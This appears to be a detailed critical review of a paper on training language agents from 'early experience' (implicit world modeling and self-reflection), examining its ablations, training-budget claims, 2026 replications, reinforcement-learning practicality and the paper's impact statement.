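The authors repeated the WebShop and ALFWorld experiments with the 8B model, using an eighth, a quarter and a half of the demonstrations. They claim that an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, about 196 recordings, is enough for their approach to beat imitation trained on all of them, and The Decoder repeated the claim. In the conference version's figure, self-reflection appears to reach 46.9% with an eighth of the data, and imitation 45.3% with all of it. But the main results table gives imitation 47.3% with all the data, so the claim fails against that baseline. Implicit world modeling reached only about 38.3% with an eighth of the data, below both baselines.

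The paper doesn't explain the two baselines. If they come from two runs, the runs differ by more than the margin the claim depends on. The comparison at equal amounts of data is much stronger, since imitation with an eighth of the demonstrations scored only 25.8%. On ALFWorld, early experience needed half the demonstrations to beat imitation with the full set, but halving the demonstrations lowered imitation's own score by only about three points.

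They also varied $K$, the number of alternatives tried at each state. On WebShop, implicit world modeling improved steadily from 47.7% with one alternative to 58.6% with eight. Self-reflection rose to 59.4% with four, then fell to 49.6% with eight. The conference version calls this "diminishing returns", which understates a drop of almost ten points. The authors suggest that when there are many alternatives, some would also have led to success, which weakens the contrast with the expert, and that the model struggles to compare so many outcomes at once. On ALFWorld, implicit world modeling with one alternative (78.1%) and self-reflection with eight (79.7%) both fell slightly below imitation (80.5%), so the gains over imitation in all 48 comparisons depend on a reasonable choice of $K$.

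The authors tested larger models on WebArena-Lite, training them with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Implicit world modeling raised the success rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 13.3% to 16.4% (22 to 27 of 165 tasks) and that of Qwen-2.5-72B from 12.7% to 17.6% (21 to 29 tasks). Self-reflection also improved both models, but by less. The small models improved too, but the task counts here are too low to tell whether the benefit grows or shrinks with model size.

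### Longer reasoning, STaR and DPO

An agent might also improve just by reasoning more, or by learning from alternative actions without seeing their results. The authors compared early experience with three such methods, using the 8B model on WebShop and ALFWorld.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Imitation, with longer reasoning | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| STaR | 25.0 | 74.2 |
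| DPO | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Implicit world modeling | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

The first method makes the model reason at greater length before it acts, with no further training. This helped the untrained model a little but made the one trained by imitation much worse. The demonstrations contained no reasoning of this kind, and the authors report that the longer chains of reasoning led to invalid actions.

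In STaR, the model writes a reason for the expert's action without seeing alternative actions or their results, and trains on the reason only if the action it leads to matches the expert's. Matches were rare, so little training data remained, and the reasons often mentioned tools or facts that didn't exist. The authors attribute the poor scores to the lack of grounding in real outcomes, but the shortage of data could also explain them.

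DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The authors labeled the expert's action in each pair as preferred and the agent's alternative as rejected. DPO used the alternatives without their results but still gained 5.8 points on WebShop and 2.3 on ALFWorld, roughly half of what implicit world modeling gained. Training collapsed within tens of steps in both environments, and the reported scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. The authors conclude that preferences are a weaker signal than observed states. The early collapse could also mean that the training settings were wrong. On ALFWorld, the final scores for DPO and implicit world modeling differ by about four tasks.

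### Did every method get the same amount of training?

Zhang and colleagues state that their methods use "exactly the same step budget" as imitation learning. In the 2025 version, they say that the total number of updates for implicit world modeling, including the pass over the triples, equals the baseline's. This is inconsistent with the numbers in the appendix. At 16 examples per update, imitation learning's two passes over 21,031 pairs in ALFWorld take about 2,630 updates, while a single pass over the 189,279 triples takes about 11,830. The first stage alone, before the model learns to choose actions, would take four and a half times the whole budget. In WebArena-Lite, one pass over the triples takes three times the imitation budget.

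The authors may have trained on only a fraction of the triples, or the equal budget may refer to the second stage. If it refers to the second stage, the world-modeling agents had far more training than the agents they were compared with. Self-reflection has a milder version of the same problem. The authors matched the number of passes, but each self-reflection pass covers explanations as well as demonstrations, so it contains more examples and much more text.

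More training on the demonstrations might not have helped the baseline, because the authors had already searched for a good number of imitation steps in each environment. But the world-modeling agents also trained on much more text from the environment, which alone could make them more familiar with its vocabulary and layout. Unless the authors held the number of updates fixed, the experiment with $K$ can't rule this out, because each extra alternative adds both new outcomes and more training.

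A suitable control would train another agent for the same number of updates on the same next states, with the action that produced each state removed from the input. This agent would become just as familiar with the environment's text but couldn't learn what each action does. For self-reflection, the model would write explanations from the same prompt without the results, and the researchers would keep the same number of explanations. Any remaining lead for early experience would then come from observing the outcomes of actions. The paper's closest comparisons are STaR and DPO, but STaR also drops the alternative actions and most of the data, and DPO changes the loss.

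## What other researchers found, and how the paper was received

In 2026, three groups trained agents with early experience and compared them with agents trained only by imitation. Most of their gains were smaller than those Zhang and colleagues had reported, and one group found a large drop in performance. Each group was comparing early experience with a rival method of its own, so none had much incentive to make early experience perform as well as possible.

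*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by a team from Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, covers both implicit world modeling and self-reflection. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues re-ran only self-reflection. In *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), Ge, Fu and colleagues re-ran self-reflection with expert demonstrations and world modeling without them. They wrote their own code because they found no official release.

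The table gives the results with expert demonstrations. The first three rows come from the Columbia and Microsoft team, the last row from Ge and colleagues, and the others from Liu and colleagues. Scores are percentages of tasks completed, except for Liu and colleagues' ScienceWorld results, which are average points out of 100.

| Environment | Model | Imitation | Implicit world modeling | Self-reflection |
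|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| ALFWorld, out-of-domain | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Qwen3-8B | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | – | 86.4 |
| ALFWorld, out-of-domain | Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | – | 79.1 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 28.0 | – | 30.9 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-8B | 21.9 | – | 22.8 |
| ALFWorld | Olmo-3-7B | 62.6 | – | 42.6 |
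| ALFWorld, out-of-domain | Olmo-3-7B | 57.0 | – | 35.3 |
| WebShop | Olmo-3-7B | 12.9 | – | 13.3 |
| ScienceWorld | Olmo-3-7B | 8.1 | – | 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | – | 88.6 |
| ALFWorld, out-of-domain | Qwen3-4B | 83.6 | – | 88.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | – | 40.9 |

Self-reflection beat imitation in ten of the fourteen comparisons, but the median gain was only 0.9 points, compared with 5.0 across the 24 comparisons in the original paper's main table. Implicit world modeling changed the score by less than a point in all three of its comparisons.

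The ALFWorld results for Qwen2.5-7B raise the most doubt about the original paper, which used the same model. Zhang and colleagues reported 78.1% for imitation and 82.8% for implicit world modeling. In the re-run, imitation alone reached 84.9%, so much of the original gain may have come from a weak imitation baseline. However, the re-run differed from the original in its training. The team seems to have mixed the next-state data with the expert actions in one round, while Zhang and colleagues trained on them in two stages.

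The team also found that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't consistently write coherent explanations, so they had GPT-4o write them for ALFWorld and GPT-4.1 for τ²-Bench. Using much stronger models should have helped self-reflection, if anything, but it also means that these agents weren't really reflecting on their own choices.

The ScienceWorld re-run by Ge and colleagues agrees best with the original. They used about 14,000 expert steps, close to the original 14,506. Self-reflection improved the score by 3.5 points, compared with the 3.9 points Zhang and colleagues had found with the same model.

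The twenty-point loss with Olmo is hard to explain. It is too large to be chance variation in testing, but it could reflect variation between training runs, which Liu and colleagues' error bars don't cover because they were calculated from three evaluations. Poor explanations could also be the cause. Olmo completed only 12% of ALFWorld tasks before training, even when told to reason step by step, so any explanations it wrote for itself may have been bad.

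### Rewarding the choice instead of the explanation

Liu and colleagues object that in self-reflection the model is "given both the explanation and the answer" and learns to reproduce them. In their own method, the model receives an expert action and one alternative in random order, reasons about them in its own words, and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action and usually 0.1 for a valid alternative, and it loses 0.5 if the answer isn't in the required format. The model then trains on the expert's actions in the ordinary way, and at test time it acts without seeing any pairs.

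With Qwen3-8B, the new method beat self-reflection by 3.3 points on ALFWorld, 1.1 on WebShop and 10.0 on ScienceWorld, though the WebShop difference is small enough to be noise. With Qwen3-4B, the two methods tied at 88.6% on ALFWorld's familiar tasks, and the new method scored three points higher on its out-of-domain tasks.

The new method also used more computing, because Qwen3-8B wrote eight answers to every question in the added stage. Liu and colleagues doubled the imitation training to check whether extra training alone could explain the gains over imitation. This left the ScienceWorld score at 22.0, against 32.9 with their method. They didn't give self-reflection the same extra training.

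Their results raise a deeper problem for early experience, which is based entirely on the states that result from an agent's alternative actions. Their method never carries out those actions and only compares them with the expert's. Its agents still improved more than those trained on explanations drawn from real outcomes. Part of the benefit of self-reflection may therefore come from seeing a plausible wrong action next to the right one.

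DPO, the preference method that collapsed within tens of steps in the original paper, also did better when Liu and colleagues used it on the same pairs to prepare an agent for imitation and then reinforcement learning. The agent scored 41.4% on WebShop and 33.6 on ScienceWorld, compared with 39.5% and 30.5 without any preparation, but did slightly worse on ALFWorld. These results make it more likely that the original collapse came from the training settings, or from using DPO as the final stage.

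Like self-reflection, the method treats the expert's action as correct, so a model that picks an equally good alternative usually gets only a tenth of the reward.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model's reasoning affects its choices. On 400 new pairs, the model picked the expert's action 86.5% of the time when it could reason first and 80.8% of the time when it had to answer at once, so most of its skill didn't depend on writing out its reasoning.

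Xiyao Wang, an author of both papers, worked on the Tau-Bench experiments for early experience and jointly supervised *Agentic Critical Training*. Wang's involvement probably helped Liu and colleagues implement self-reflection properly, but they still had a stake in the comparison.

### World modeling without demonstrations

The Columbia and Microsoft team wanted to keep next-state prediction but drop the experts. Their criticism of the original training loss is that it demands the exact wording of the next state, when an agent needs only the meaning. In their method, the model reasons about an action and then describes the state it expects. A separate embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that similar meanings lie close together, compares the description with the real state. If $\hat{s}$ is the predicted state, $s$ the real one and $E$ the embedding, the reward is

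$$r(\hat{s}, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\bigl(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\bigr) < \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so predictions that are close enough in meaning earn the reward. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.2 in ALFWorld. The model then trains on this reward with GRPO, and nobody has to judge whether the action was good.

A prediction that is "close enough" can still contain an error that matters. In one example, the task is to put a knife on a side table, and the model predicts that it will find a knife on the countertop. The real countertop has two butter knives and no knife. The team therefore paid people to check predictions without knowing which model had made them. For ALFWorld, these reviewers judged 67% of predictions adequate after training, up from 11% before. The automatic measure had given 76%, which was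 somewhat too high, but the reviewers' ratings confirmed the improvement.

To compare this with supervised next-state prediction, the team trained another agent on the same data with the ordinary loss.

| Training, without expert demonstrations | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Supervised next-state prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Rewarded next-state prediction | 32.6 | 38.8 |
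| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised prediction, then reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Rewarded prediction, then reinforcement learning | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Supervised prediction on its own made the agents worse. Zhang and colleagues always followed it with training on expert actions, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it confirms how much their method depended on that second stage. Supervised prediction also gave no clear advantage to later reinforcement learning. Agents that started with it scored slightly lower on ALFWorld than those that didn't, and their gain on τ²-Bench was within the error bars.

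Training on ALFWorld data with supervised prediction also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 10.1 points, compared with 2.4 points for rewarded prediction. Zhang and colleagues' eight agent benchmarks could not show this drop.

When a customer-service tool returned a record, the team also replaced values such as the customer's ID with a description of the field, so the model couldn't memorise them. Early experience has the same problem, and similar masking would have kept Sophia Nguyen's user ID out of its self-reflection data.

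*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* claims to beat training on expert data in ALFWorld, but the comparison is unequal because its 87.9% score includes reinforcement learning on task success, while the 83.1% average for implicit world modeling does not. When Zhang and colleagues added GRPO to the same Qwen model, they reached 96.9% with implicit world modeling and 97.7% with self-reflection, although their test conditions differed.

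Ge and colleagues' main comparison with early experience also left out expert actions, and it is not a faithful replication. They had the untrained model attempt each task four times, kept the highest-scoring attempt, and took three steps from it. The model trained for one pass on predicting what followed those steps, then trained with GRPO. For WebShop, this produced about 15,000 examples, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 122,954. The data included no alternative actions from a shared state, and selecting attempts by score introduced a reward at the start.

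Across four environments and two models, agents with this preparation beat agents trained only with GRPO in three of eight comparisons. On WebShop they did worse with both models, by 5.9 points with Qwen and 3.8 with Llama. The result indicates that a small amount of next-state prediction is unreliable preparation for reinforcement learning, but it provides little evidence about the original method.

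In Counterfactual Distillation, the agent looks back over an attempt, identifies a bad step, returns to it and chooses again with the lesson in mind. The model then learns to make the revised choice without being shown the lesson. Its advantage over the reduced version of early experience was clearest when an agent had 128 tries at each task and it led in all eight comparisons. It led in five when the agent had one try, which is all an agent gets when submitting a real visa application.

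### Is reinforcement learning still impractical?

Zhang and colleagues justified early experience partly by arguing that reinforcement learning was not yet ready for most language agents. By 2026, small academic teams were routinely using reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Ge and colleagues report that their GRPO runs took 6 to 20 hours on four or eight GPUs. The Columbia and Microsoft team trained an agent for ALFWorld in 28 hours on two GPUs.

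Ge and colleagues' results also weaken the original paper's case that an agent needs supervised training first. Zhang and colleagues had applied GRPO to Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop without that training and reached 0.8%. Ge and colleagues reached 55.0% with the same model and training framework, so the earlier low score was probably due to the prompts or the training settings. Supervised training still seems worthwhile, since Zhang and colleagues reached 80.5% when they used imitation learning before GRPO.

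Customer service tasks were harder for reinforcement learning. On τ²-Bench, training took five days on eight GPUs (960 GPU-hours), and the agent still scored 5.7 points below one trained by imitation. The benchmark has only 178 training tasks and long conversations, the conditions Zhang and colleagues had warned about.

Some of Su's co-authors still considered the problem unsolved. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning in real environments "impractical for general-purpose agents". Eleven of its eighteen authors, including Kai Zhang, had also worked on *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. Their system, DreamGym, replaces the environment with a language model that reasons about each action, generates the next state and determines whether the agent has succeeded. It also takes tasks that the agent completes only some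 of the time and generates harder versions of them.

Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym beat all their baselines by more than 30% on WebArena. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but resource-intensive, it matched that approach using only synthetic experience. But the rewards are then only as good as the model's judgement. On the visa form, a simulator without the passport details can't check whether the agent entered the right expiry date.

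The paper's original premise is therefore too broad. Reinforcement learning is practical where a developer has a resettable simulator and a program that can check whether the agent succeeded. Live websites, the paper's main example, have neither, so training in simulators doesn't show that reinforcement learning works on them.

### Reception

ICML accepted the paper and The Decoder wrote about it, but neither provided new measurements. Researchers who built on the paper were more informative, and they often described it less generously than its authors had. Liu and colleagues treat self-reflection as imitation with longer texts, and the Columbia and Microsoft team list both of the paper's methods among those that require expert data. These descriptions seem fair, since every action the agent learns to take still comes from an expert.

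In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) at Woven by Toyota adapt both methods to a task where the goal is to imitate people. They simulate shoppers and film viewers to test recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films. They treat a real person's choices as the expert's and have the model explain why each choice suited that person's tastes. In a test of whether an agent could tell which films its human counterpart had interacted with, accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 79.1% for the best earlier simulator.

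That comparison is with other simulators, so it doesn't show how much early experience contributed. The method can teach a household agent to repeat a person's mistakes. That isn't a problem in this application, because a simulated shopper is supposed to make the same poor purchases as the person it imitates. The explanations can still be wrong about why the person made those purchases.

### Su's company and the question of risk

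Su later co-founded NeoCognition, which announced $40 million in funding in April 2026 to build agents that learn on the job. He now has a financial interest in the idea that agents can become reliable through experience, which could bias his statements about it.

In the ICML paper's short impact statement, Zhang and colleagues warn that needing less data "could lower barriers to training agents for malicious purposes", and suggest that deployment guidelines and access controls may be needed as agents mature on the open web. The concern is reasonable, though the method still requires demonstrations of the task. The need for a safe place to practise is less of an obstacle, because someone training an agent to commit fraud has little reason to protect the websites it practises on.

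The statement covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. It doesn't mention that trial actions can place orders or delete files, even though Chen and colleagues cite deleting an item on a real website as an example of an irreversible action. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* recommends isolated environments and safety filters in its impact statement. The omission matters more for agents that learn on the job, because their mistakes happen in a customer's real systems. These agents also keep changing after release, so a safety test they passed beforehand may no longer apply a month later.
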